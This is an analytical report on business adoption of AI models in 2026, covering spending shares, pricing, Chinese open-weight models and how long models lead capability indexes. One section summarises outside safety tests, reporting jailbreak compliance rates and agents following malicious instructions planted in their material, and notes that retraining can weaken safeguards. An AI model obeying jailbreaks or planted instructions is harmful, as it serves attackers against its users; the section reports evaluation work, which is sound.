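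Not all of that increase was due to GPT-5.6. Spending across all labs on Vercel's gateway rose by 37% in July, slightly more than OpenAI's enterprise revenue did. Vercel also found that 85% of the volume OpenAI added that month went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family, rather than to GPT-5.6. But customers who upgraded from an older OpenAI model to Sol wouldn't appear in that figure, since they would be replacing tokens, not adding them.

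Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic says it came close to Fable 5 in ability. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about Hammond's article, lists Ramp's July spending by model. Opus 4.8 was first with 28.0%, Fable 5 had 8.0% and Opus 5 had 3.5%. These percentages are probably shares of spending on all labs' models. Willison calls them a breakdown of Anthropic spending, but the ten models listed, all Anthropic's, add up to only 63%.

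Opus 5's 3.5% came from eight days of sales, while Fable 5 was on sale all month. If Fable 5's sales were steady, Opus 5 was already bringing in about 1.7 times as much per day. Hammond reports that by 23 August, Opus 5 had also passed Fable 5 in total spending since its launch.

Anthropic's Opus 5 doesn't seem to have taken much business from the company's Fable 5, whose share stayed at about 11% during August. Most of Opus 5's usage more likely came from new projects and from Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model at the same price.

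### Was Fable 5 really a weak seller?

Fable 5 did much better in Vercel's gateway data for July, where it quickly grew to 13.2% of all spending, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together made up 65.1%, so Fable 5 accounted for about a fifth of spending on them. That share is nearly twice what it was on Ramp and not far below Sol's 23% share of spending on OpenAI's models.

The Vercel and Ramp data are closer than they appear. Fable 5 received 13.2% of spending on all labs on Vercel and probably about 8% on Ramp, and Opus 4.8 ranked first in both. Ramp's sample includes more ordinary businesses than Vercel's, which consists of developers who can change models easily.

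Vercel also found that nine in ten teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before the withdrawal, which is unsurprising because the model had been on sale for only a few days in June. Daily volume on its return was almost exactly the same as before, though it came from a different and probably larger group of teams. Many of them may have been trying the model on a few tasks.

Fable 5 sold well for a model at twice the usual price, but it didn't become the default. Hammond notes that this broke companies' pattern of moving to the most powerful model available.

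### Why customers held back

Ramp's lead economist and the analysts and investors who spoke to Hammond all cited price first. A team that spends $10,000 a month on Opus 4.8 would pay $20,000 for the same number of Fable 5 tokens. Unless Fable 5 finishes the work with half the tokens, its better results have to be worth the extra money. Price would also explain why Sol spread further among OpenAI's customers and why customers adopted Opus 5 so quickly.

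Price mattered because the cheaper models were good enough. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, told Hammond that most people don't need the most capable models. Accel has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, so Clements had little reason to play down demand for the company's most expensive model. Anthropic also recommends a cheaper model, now Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office work.

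Data retention was another obstacle. Anthropic keeps customers' inputs to Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Companies whose policies forbid leaving data with suppliers need a special arrangement to use these models. Ramp's lead economist told Hammond that the retention rules hurt adoption, and Hammond attributes the rules to the Trump administration. Neither gives figures. If retention had been the main problem, regulated firms should have bought much less of Fable 5 than other firms did, but Ramp hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether they did.

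The model's safeguards may have put off some customers too. Fable 5 routed queries on sensitive cybersecurity topics to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later adjusted the biology safeguards because they were blocking too many harmless questions. A security company or a drug developer had less reason to pay double for Fable 5 if a cheaper model would often answer its questions. But this could only have affected some industries, while Fable 5's low share was an average across all of Ramp's token customers.

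By late August, Hammond's sources thought political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance. Price is the best-supported explanation, but mainly because Opus 5 is such a well-matched comparison. Both models came from the same lab and were on sale in the same weeks, and customers could switch between them without a new contract.

### GPT-6 Astra

The price explanation fits OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, less well. Astra cost the same as Fable 5, yet it soon passed Fable on Ramp's chart of spending by model. OpenAI also overtook Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter within about a week of Astra's release on 3 September.

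A lab's share of spending can rise just because its average price does. OpenAI's tokens cost an average of $0.48 per million in the Ramp data Roytburg reported on 9 September, and $0.80, two-thirds more, in Ramp's data for the week ending 25 September. If OpenAI started with 35% of spending and its average price rose by two-thirds, its share would reach 47% even if every customer used as many tokens as before. Ramp's actual figure for that week was 44.2%, so customers upgrading from Sol to Astra could have produced a large part of the increase without any work leaving Anthropic.

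OpenAI did gain some customers. Its adoption share rose by 1.1 points in September, more than in June, July and August combined, while Anthropic's rose by 0.2 points. Some of the new customers may have kept most of their work with Anthropic.

The gain in spending didn't last. By the week ending 23 October, OpenAI's share had fallen to 35.1%, and Anthropic's had risen from 51.3% to 60.5%. Total token spending in the sample had grown by 8.9% and token volume by 37.1%. OpenAI's customers were therefore using about 27% more tokens than four weeks earlier and spending about 14% less. These estimates are rough, because Ramp's separate price series implies a bigger fall in price. Ramp doesn't attribute the change to any release.

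Data from a single week can also mislead. Ramp's data show spending on Anthropic about 28% higher in the October week than in the September one. Yet Kharazian reports that token spending over the whole of October grew by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI. The September week probably caught OpenAI near a peak and Anthropic in a dip. A lab that looked only at weekly charts would have seen a sharp loss of business in September.

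### Gemini 4 and the November releases

According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, at first only for cyberdefense. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, Google's share of token spending on Ramp rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, while its share of tokens fell from 1.5% to 1.3%. These changes are small and the launch was limited, so Argon had no measurable effect. These figures don't cover the more widely useful Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out in the last week of October.

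The first sign of a larger effect was on OpenRouter, where Google narrowly passed Anthropic in spending at the end of November, about a month after Carbon's release. The same may not happen with large companies' coding agents, which account for much of the spending in this market. Ramp (2026) found that the share of cached tokens, the reread text typical of agents, is less than half as large in Google's usage as in its competitors'.

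Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Ramp's November update covers only the period through October, so it doesn't include businesses' response to either model. If price limited use of Fable 5, the cheaper Fable 5.2 should take a larger share of Anthropic's tokens, not only of its revenue. But price wouldn't be the only possible reason for an increase, since Fable 5.2 is also a better model and some customers who need zero data retention can now use it.

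### What else changed in the same weeks

Releases are now so frequent that the effect of any one is hard to isolate. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) counts about 20 new models a month from the major labs. In July 2026, Fable 5 returned, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 came out, Anthropic changed its subscriptions, and the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3. A rise in usage at the end of that month could be due to any of these events or to something else.

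Spending on Vercel's gateway was already growing fast before July. It rose by 43% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), and by 27% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). July's 37% lies between the two, so growth wasn't unusual in the month with the most important releases of the summer.

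New products can increase usage without a new model. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June its coding agent, Codex, generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers used in Codex and ChatGPT combined. Since February, weekly Codex users had increased 5-fold in engineering departments, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal. This growth came before GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since extended similar tools to other office workers with ChatGPT Work. Some of July's extra revenue would therefore probably have come even without the new model.

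Price cuts directly affect the spending figures. According to Roytburg, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 38% between 1 August and early September, and Anthropic's by 22%. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. Rike and Buchanan report that Anthropic responded in early October by releasing Haiku 5.5 and cutting prices by 90% to match Luna. In months with such price cuts, token shares are a better guide than spending to how usage was split between labs, though they favor labs with cheap models.

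Holidays also affect usage, because people still direct most business use of AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, just as their card spending does. Spending per employee at the heaviest-spending 1% of firms on Ramp fell 13% in August and rose 11.7% in September, when engineers returned from holiday and Astra came out.

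SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) considers whether a seasonal dip or price cuts explain Anthropic's slower growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.40 billion in the third quarter, $1.44 billion less than in the second. SaaStr calculates that an August dip would have to be about two and a half times as large as the usual Christmas dip to explain the gap. It favors price cuts as the explanation, but cites an estimate that they cost Anthropic about $600 million. That is less than half the gap, so neither explanation is enough.

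However, the time of year is a poor explanation for changes in the labs' relative shares. Many companies pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so vacations should reduce usage of both by similar proportions.

Fable 5's withdrawal was the closest thing to an experiment, because the government removed the model for reasons unrelated to demand. When it came back three weeks later, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned to the previous level almost at once. This is good evidence that usage follows a model's availability within days, at least among developers, but it doesn't show that companies choose their supplier that way. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that Anthropic's adoption share rose by 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, even though customers couldn't use Fable 5 for most of the month.

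### Does each new model move less than the last?

Tunguz, a venture investor, argued in August that each new leading model should move less market share than the one before it. He expects companies to settle on one or two suppliers and to keep using the same model for a task once it does the task well enough. Cheaper models are also catching up. On one widely used index, the best open-weight model scored 48% as high as the best model overall in mid-2025 and 80% as high by May 2026.

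If Tunguz is right, a lab would gain less business by releasing early, and the pressure to shorten safety testing should weaken with each generation. His evidence comes from OpenRouter, where he counted tokens from models within 10% of the best available score. Between November 2025 and May 2026, their share fell from about 17.5% in the first 13 weeks to 14.6% in the last 13. In mid-August, six models handled 80% of the top models' traffic. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, which he compares with about $20 for Fable 5.

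The figures show that most tokens on OpenRouter don't go to the best models, but not how much each release changed those models' share. They measure the combined share of several models over months, while new users kept joining, and they end before Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Token share also understates the leading models' share of spending. If their tokens cost ten times as much as other tokens, 16% of tokens would account for 66% of spending.

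Tunguz also cites Ramp's figures for Fable 5. They are lower than the 45% Menlo reported for Sonnet 4 a year earlier, but Menlo counted users, while Ramp counted tokens and dollars. In the month when Fable 5 had 6% of Anthropic's tokens, Sol reached a quarter of OpenAI's. Spending on Astra rose quickly just three weeks after Tunguz made his prediction.

The launches so far suggest that customers upgrade quickly when the new model costs about as much as the old one, as Sonnet 4, Sol and Opus 5 did. When it costs twice as much, some still upgrade, and their higher bills can sharply increase the lab's share of customer spending, but it is less clear that other customers follow. Vercel's July data also suggest that customers are still changing which models they use. Among teams with substantial traffic in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

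The table lists launch prices per million input and output tokens. The last column is the most likely reading of each change.

| Release | Date | Price | What moved | Time | Main kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | $3 / $15 | Reached 45% of Anthropic's users | 1 month | Upgrade |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | $2 / $12 | Google's adoption share rose 0.7 points | Month of release | First choice or second supplier |
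| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | $5 / $25 | All agent tokens on OpenRouter tripled | 1 week | New work |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026; back 1 July | $10 / $50 | Reached 6% of Anthropic tokens, 11.4% of spending | 1 month from return | Upgrade |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 / $25 | Reached 25% of OpenAI tokens, 23% of spending | About 1 month | Upgrade |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | $5 / $25 | Passed Fable 5 in spending | Within 1 month | Upgrade |
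| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | $10 / $50 | OpenAI passed Anthropic in OpenRouter spending | About 1 week | Upgrade, some second suppliers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 1 Oct 2026 | – | Google's token spend share rose from 1.6% to 1.9% | 4 weeks | Too small to tell |

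## What usage did after releases by Chinese labs

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access immediately. No government could cut off users of most of the leading Chinese models this way, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough of the right chips can download a copy and run it.

A new open-weight model can reach customers through many sellers at once. Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud nine days after the model came out in January 2025. On OpenRouter, several hosts often compete to serve the same model, and OpenRouter reports that its number of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in a year. A company that already buys from one of these sellers can try the model without signing anything with a Chinese lab.

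A company that hosts a Chinese lab's model may need an agreement with the lab. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to it. But Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting Kimi K3. This suggests that these companies couldn't sell access to it without a deal.

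Open-weight use is also harder to count. Vercel counts a model toward a Chinese lab's share of tokens or spending only if the lab runs the model itself, so K3 running on an American host doesn't count toward Moonshot's. Ramp can't see which model a company runs, so it uses payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to many labs' models, as a proxy for open-weight use. Some of the platforms' customers use only closed models, so Ramp thinks the true figure is lower. But the proxy also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own servers and pay no AI supplier.

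### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later its chat app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

Businesses reacted much less. By the middle of the year, DeepSeek had about 1% of enterprise use, and *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) found enterprise spending concentrating on a few closed models. Little had changed by December. *Executive Summary*, an online digest of AI market research, cites Menlo's figure of 1% of enterprise API use for all Chinese open-weight models combined.

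Developers on OpenRouter were much keener on Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Usage jumped at major releases and stayed up afterward, which they took as a sign that developers were using the models for real work and not just testing them. R1 doesn't explain most of the growth, which came mainly in the second half of 2025, when developers also had Moonshot's Kimi K2 and new Qwen models from Alibaba.

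Large companies could buy R1 from a cloud supplier they already used, so lack of access can't explain the 1%. *Executive Summary* attributes the figure to support, compliance paperwork and the cost of running models in-house, not to the models' performance.

DeepSeek's big gain on Vercel's gateway came more than a year after it released R1. Its share of tokens rose from under 1% in April 2026 to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel. By July it had a quarter of all tokens, most of them from V4 Flash, its cheapest model.

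### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 for agents that work through long tasks. Around the launch, its share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from 0.60% to 5.06% in a week. Moonshot's share for all of July was only 2.3%, four times its June share, according to Vercel's monthly report.

The two figures are compatible because K3 was on sale for only 16 days of the month. If Moonshot's share was 0.6% until the launch and total daily spending was steady, its share averaged about 3.9% from then on. K3's daily volume also tripled between launch week and the last week of July, so a share of around 5% at some point is plausible.

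Spending seems to have continued after the launch. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models took 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, up from 8.6% in July. Menlo's September survey found that open models received 4% of US enterprise spending on all models, and that Kimi models received 61% of that 4%, or about 2.4% of the total. Businesses were therefore still paying for Kimi two months after the launch, but Menlo's companies aren't Vercel's customers, so these figures don't show that its share held steady.

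K3 may not have stayed in use for long. The gateway company ngrok was offering a successor by 9 November (*Try Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra, Hy4, and Gemma 4*, 2026). Cawley (2026) puts the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway at six weeks in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*.

Vercel says demand for K3 was "new rather than diverted" because older Kimi models lost only a little volume. That rules out a simple upgrade by Moonshot's existing users, but customers could still have moved work from other labs. The four largest US labs' share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, with Google losing the most. But total spending grew by 37%, so spending on those four labs still rose by about 28%.

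GLM 5.2 was also on sale in the same month as K3, and its daily volume had grown about 50-fold in the two weeks after its June release. Together, Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending. Moonshot's share of total spending rose by about 1.7 points, so Z.ai's must have risen by more than 2. Z.ai's less famous launch therefore brought in more new spending that month, although GLM 5.2 had two more weeks of sales than K3.

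K3's launch had little visible effect in Ramp's data. The share of AI-spending businesses that paid for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. The increase was about 0.3 points a month both before and after the launch. The August figure, which Ramp published in September, equals 3.6% of all businesses in its sample.

Platform customers were already heavy users of AI. Ramp found that in June they spent a median of $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for businesses that spend on AI, and 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Nolan, new buyers were still choosing the American labs. In July, the month of K3's release, Anthropic's adoption share rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%.

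### Many tokens, little money

*The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that in July, Chinese models took the top five places by tokens on OpenRouter and more than 60% of its traffic. Menlo's figure for all open models is much lower, at 19% of tokens, largely because it covers enterprises rather than OpenRouter's users. Those tokens brought in only 4% of enterprise spending because of their lower prices.

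Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens, 19 million of them from open models. At the average prices in 岳's article, the open tokens cost 19 × $0.13, or $2.47. The other 81 million cost 81 × $0.70, or $56.70. Open models therefore account for $2.47 of the $59.17 bill, or 4.2%.

The same arithmetic, done in reverse, gives the ratio of closed-model to open-model token prices from their shares of tokens and spending.

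| Source | Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| Vercel | July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Vaughan-Nichols, from Vercel data | August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| Menlo Ventures | September | 19% | 4% | 5.6 times |
| OpenRouter | November | 78% | Just over 25% | About 10 times |

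The ratio on Vercel's gateway fell in July because GLM 5.2 and K3 aren't especially cheap. Vercel puts their price per token at more than 11 times DeepSeek's. Customers were paying for these two models to do difficult work, which had gone almost entirely to closed models in Vercel's earlier data.

In Menlo's figures, the price gap between open and closed models widened over the year to September. Open models had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending in 2025, which implies that an open token cost about half as much as a closed one. It now costs less than a fifth as much. Nearly all of that change came from open models, whose average price fell to about a third of what it had been. The same calculation puts the average closed price in 2025 at about $0.75, close to today's $0.70.

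Chinese models' 89% share of spending on open models, Menlo's most quoted figure on China, is about 3.6% of enterprise spending on all models. Some of that money pays for hosting, so it may not all reach Chinese labs.

DeepSeek's accounts show that a large share of tokens can bring in little revenue. Nolan cites a report that the company had revenue of $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $10 million a month. By August, OpenAI's monthly revenue was more than 300 times as high. DeepSeek made a net loss, but its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so it doesn't appear to be selling tokens below cost.

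This matters more than the token rankings for a US lab deciding when to release its next model. The lab can lose a lot of simple work to DeepSeek with little effect on its revenue. K3 and GLM 5.2 compete for better-paid work, but customers choose them largely on price, and an American lab wouldn't win those customers back just by releasing an equally expensive model a few weeks earlier.

### Who uses Chinese models

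In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the committees found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs had little reason to praise the models, since they want to restrict them. But their examples don't show how much of each company's work runs on Chinese models.

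Cursor's maker and Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, also choose models for their customers. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that while Harvey was customizing closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, meaning it spent $1.50 to serve every $1 of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model, Tenet, by training K3 further. Harvey says Tenet beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

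Thomson Reuters is a clearer example of a company moving work away from an American lab's model. In August it announced Thomson-1, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, for document review that it had previously given to Claude. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results.

Both companies sell specialist software and have engineers who can retrain a model. Most businesses don't, but they may start using a Chinese model when a supplier like Harvey does, without that use showing up in Ramp's or Vercel's figures.

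### What holds other companies back

In a16z's January 2026 survey, six months before K3's release, more than a third of companies preferred closed models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that the preference was growing. Performance has since become a weaker objection to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September, the four best models on Artificial Analysis's capability index were closed and the next four were open. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months.

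A company can keep its data out of China by running a Chinese model on its own servers or an American host's, but the model may still be easy to manipulate, or its training may have left behavior that nobody has found yet. The House chairs call the spread of these models a security risk and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. However good K3 is, a defense contractor would be unwise to build on it while that proposal is open.

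The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. This looks exaggerated for a company that only sends prompts through a gateway, since Kim's study of retired models found a median of six added lines of code. The warning is more plausible for Harvey, which trained its product on top of K3 and would have to repeat that work on another model.

Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September, according to Mozilla. The possibility of another attempt is still a risk, especially for companies whose security and legal reviews take months. Developers' tools are a smaller obstacle. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in August that many coding tools still needed changes before they could work with any lab's model, and that enterprise adoption was early. Usage on Vercel's gateway kept rising anyway, and in October heise online (2026) reported that open-weight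 models had passed 70% of the gateway's tokens.

### The safety tests that Chinese labs publish

A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model after release can block certain requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, it can do that only on its own service, so safety tests before release matter more.

DeepSeek's original report on R1, in January 2025, described the model's training and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but gave no results from safety tests. DeepSeek published safety results that September in *Nature*, in Guo and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They rated the model's safety as moderate without a filter, about the same as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. A company that runs R1 elsewhere has no such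 filter unless it adds one.

Moonshot published safety results sooner for K2, K3's predecessor. The Kimi team's *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), published in the month K2 was released, compares the model with DeepSeek and Qwen models under automated attacks designed to draw out harmful answers. These attacks measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The leading American labs also test how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, which these attacks don't measure.

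Outside testers found R1's safeguards weak. Kassianik and Karbasi of Cisco, in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, which blocked none. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). With a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around safeguards), that version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The center is part of a government competing with China in AI, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

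Even thorough tests of K3 wouldn't cover Harvey's Tenet, a retrained version of K3, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Harvey would have to test Tenet separately.

Users sometimes don't know which company's tests to look for. In August 2026, developers were trying and praising an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it had built the model and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. Nolan reports that Z.ai was thought to be close to releasing a larger version, which many people expected to rival the best American models at cyberattacks.

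## How long a model, and its maker, stays in front

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led a widely used index of AI capability for two days, from 1 September 2026 until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it on 3 September. Anthropic stayed ahead of OpenAI in adoption share on Ramp, where it had led since April.

Tenure is how long a model or lab stays first on a stated measure. Claims about how quickly models go out of date often mix up three kinds of tenure. A model's capability tenure is how long it has the best score on an index of test results. Its usage tenure is how long it receives more tokens or money than any other model on a given service. A lab's tenure among customers is how long it leads in adoption share or spend share, whichever models it is selling.

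The most capable model often does not bring in the most revenue. In July 2026, Fable 5 led the capability index, but customers on both Ramp and Vercel spent more on Opus 4.8, which scored almost five points lower.

### Where the 41 days come from

Tunguz (2026) wrote in *The AI Colander* that the average frontier model "maintains its crown for 41 days". His footnote cites an earlier post of his, apparently from early 2025, which lists four cases in which a rival caught up with a leading model. Claude 3 took 366 days to pass GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 11 days to match GPT-4 Turbo. A Google reasoning model took 141 days to match OpenAI's first one, and DeepSeek then reached the same level in 41 days.

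The four numbers average 140 days, and their median is 91. The 41-day figure is only the last one on the list, but Tunguz presented it as an average when reusing it a year and a half later.

Most of these intervals also measure how long a rival took to catch up, not how long a model stayed first. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.7 and OpenAI's o1, the leader when R1 came out, scores 142.7. R1 therefore did not end o1's lead on the index, which lasted until March 2025.

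### Tenure on the Epoch index

The index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which can be written as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.2. A model rated 160 would score 50% on it, one rated 161 would score 55% and one rated 165 would score 73%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so adding a new model or benchmark can slightly change every other model's rating.

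GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, far longer than any model since. Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders through June 2026, and their median time in front was about seven weeks.

The table shows the leads since GPT-5, calculated from release dates. The underlying scores come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 and, for later models, from its articles and newsletter.

| Model | Lab | Took first place | Days in front |
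|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 Sept 2026 | 2 |
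| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 Sept 2026 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 Nov 2026 | 26 by 5 Dec, if the near-tie doesn't count |

Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Fable 5.2's release, 19 models took first place and then lost it. Their leads lasted 52 days on average, with a median of 49. The 41-day figure is a bit low but not far off, though its closeness is luck given the method Tunguz used.

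The average depends on several choices about what to count.

| What counts as a lead | Number of leads | Mean days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every completed lead after GPT-4's | 19 | 52 | 49 |
| The same, plus GPT-4's own | 20 | 67 | 52 |
| The same 19, plus Fable 5.2's lead up to 17 November | 20 | 50 | 48 |
| The same 19, plus Fable 5.2's lead up to 5 December | 20 | 51 | 48 |
| Only leads that a new model ended by at least one point | 15 | 63 | 56 |
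| Leads by lab, not by model | 10 | 98 | 78 |

Near-ties matter more than the unfinished lead, because Epoch treats any higher score as a change of leader, however small the margin. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a model that arrives 52 days after the last leader would typically beat it by only two points. That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

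GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 have changed places in Epoch's data, though neither model was altered. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in an earlier version, by 161.3 to 161.0, but by September Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. If the earlier order was right, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 131 days, until Fable 5.1 came out, rather than 47.

Fable 5.2's lead was much clearer. Epoch first rated GPT-6 Astra at 166, but its newsletter of 11 November put Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174. That five-point gap was the biggest step since o1 in 2024. But Anthropic's large lead over its rivals lasted about a week. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed two models at the top of the index, because GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

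Leaving an unfinished lead out of an average ignores a lead that may turn out to be long, while counting it as if it had ended understates its length. With 19 other leads, the choice changes the mean by only a day or two, but it would matter in an average of the past few months.

These intervals shortened sharply once, when GPT-4's long lead ended. The evidence of any further shortening is weak, although Tunguz's earlier post also argued that they were shrinking toward days. The nine leads after GPT-4's averaged 58 days, and the ten after that averaged 46. Fable 5.1's two-day lead accounts for part of the difference, and counting Fable 5 and 5.1 as one model raises the recent average to 51 days.

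Capability tenure also includes days when customers could not use the model. Fable 5 was off the market for about three weeks of its 84 days in front.

### A different index, a different leader

When Fable 5.1 came out, the newsletter Latent Space listed scores from another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 66 for Fable 5.1, 63 for Opus 5 and 62 for Fable 5. On those scores, Fable 5 lost its lead to Anthropic's own Opus 5 on 24 July, after at most 45 days. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 never passed Fable 5.

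The indexes disagreed again in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) kept Fable 5.2 first and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Fable 5.2 was therefore still first, tied for first or no longer first, depending on the test.

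For a company choosing a model, the type of work matters more than the overall ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. In these first ratings, Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A team that used AI only to write code had no reason to think the best model for its work had changed on 3 September.

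### How long users stay with a model

Usage doesn't collapse when a model loses first place on an index. Researchers measure how long usage lasts with cohort retention. They group users by the month they first used a model, then check what percentage of each group, or cohort, still uses it in later months. If 1,000 developers first try a model in May and 400 still use it in October, the May cohort's retention at month five is 40%.

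The largest public study of this kind, by OpenRouter and a16z (Aubakirova et al.), covers more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic from billions of requests, mostly made between November 2024 and November 2025.

*State of AI*, a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that a model's earliest users sometimes stay far longer than people who arrive later, and named this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. Many users have a task that no existing model does well enough, and they try each new release on it. When one does it well enough, they build their work around it and have little reason to keep looking. People who arrive months later usually had other models that could do their task, so they leave more easily.

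According to Tunguz's summary of the study, retention ranged from high single digits to about 40%, and the best early cohorts were near the top of that range at month five. He compares this with about 80% for Facebook and Instagram, a few percent for a typical mobile game, and roughly 90% for business software, a figure he calls an aggressive assumption.

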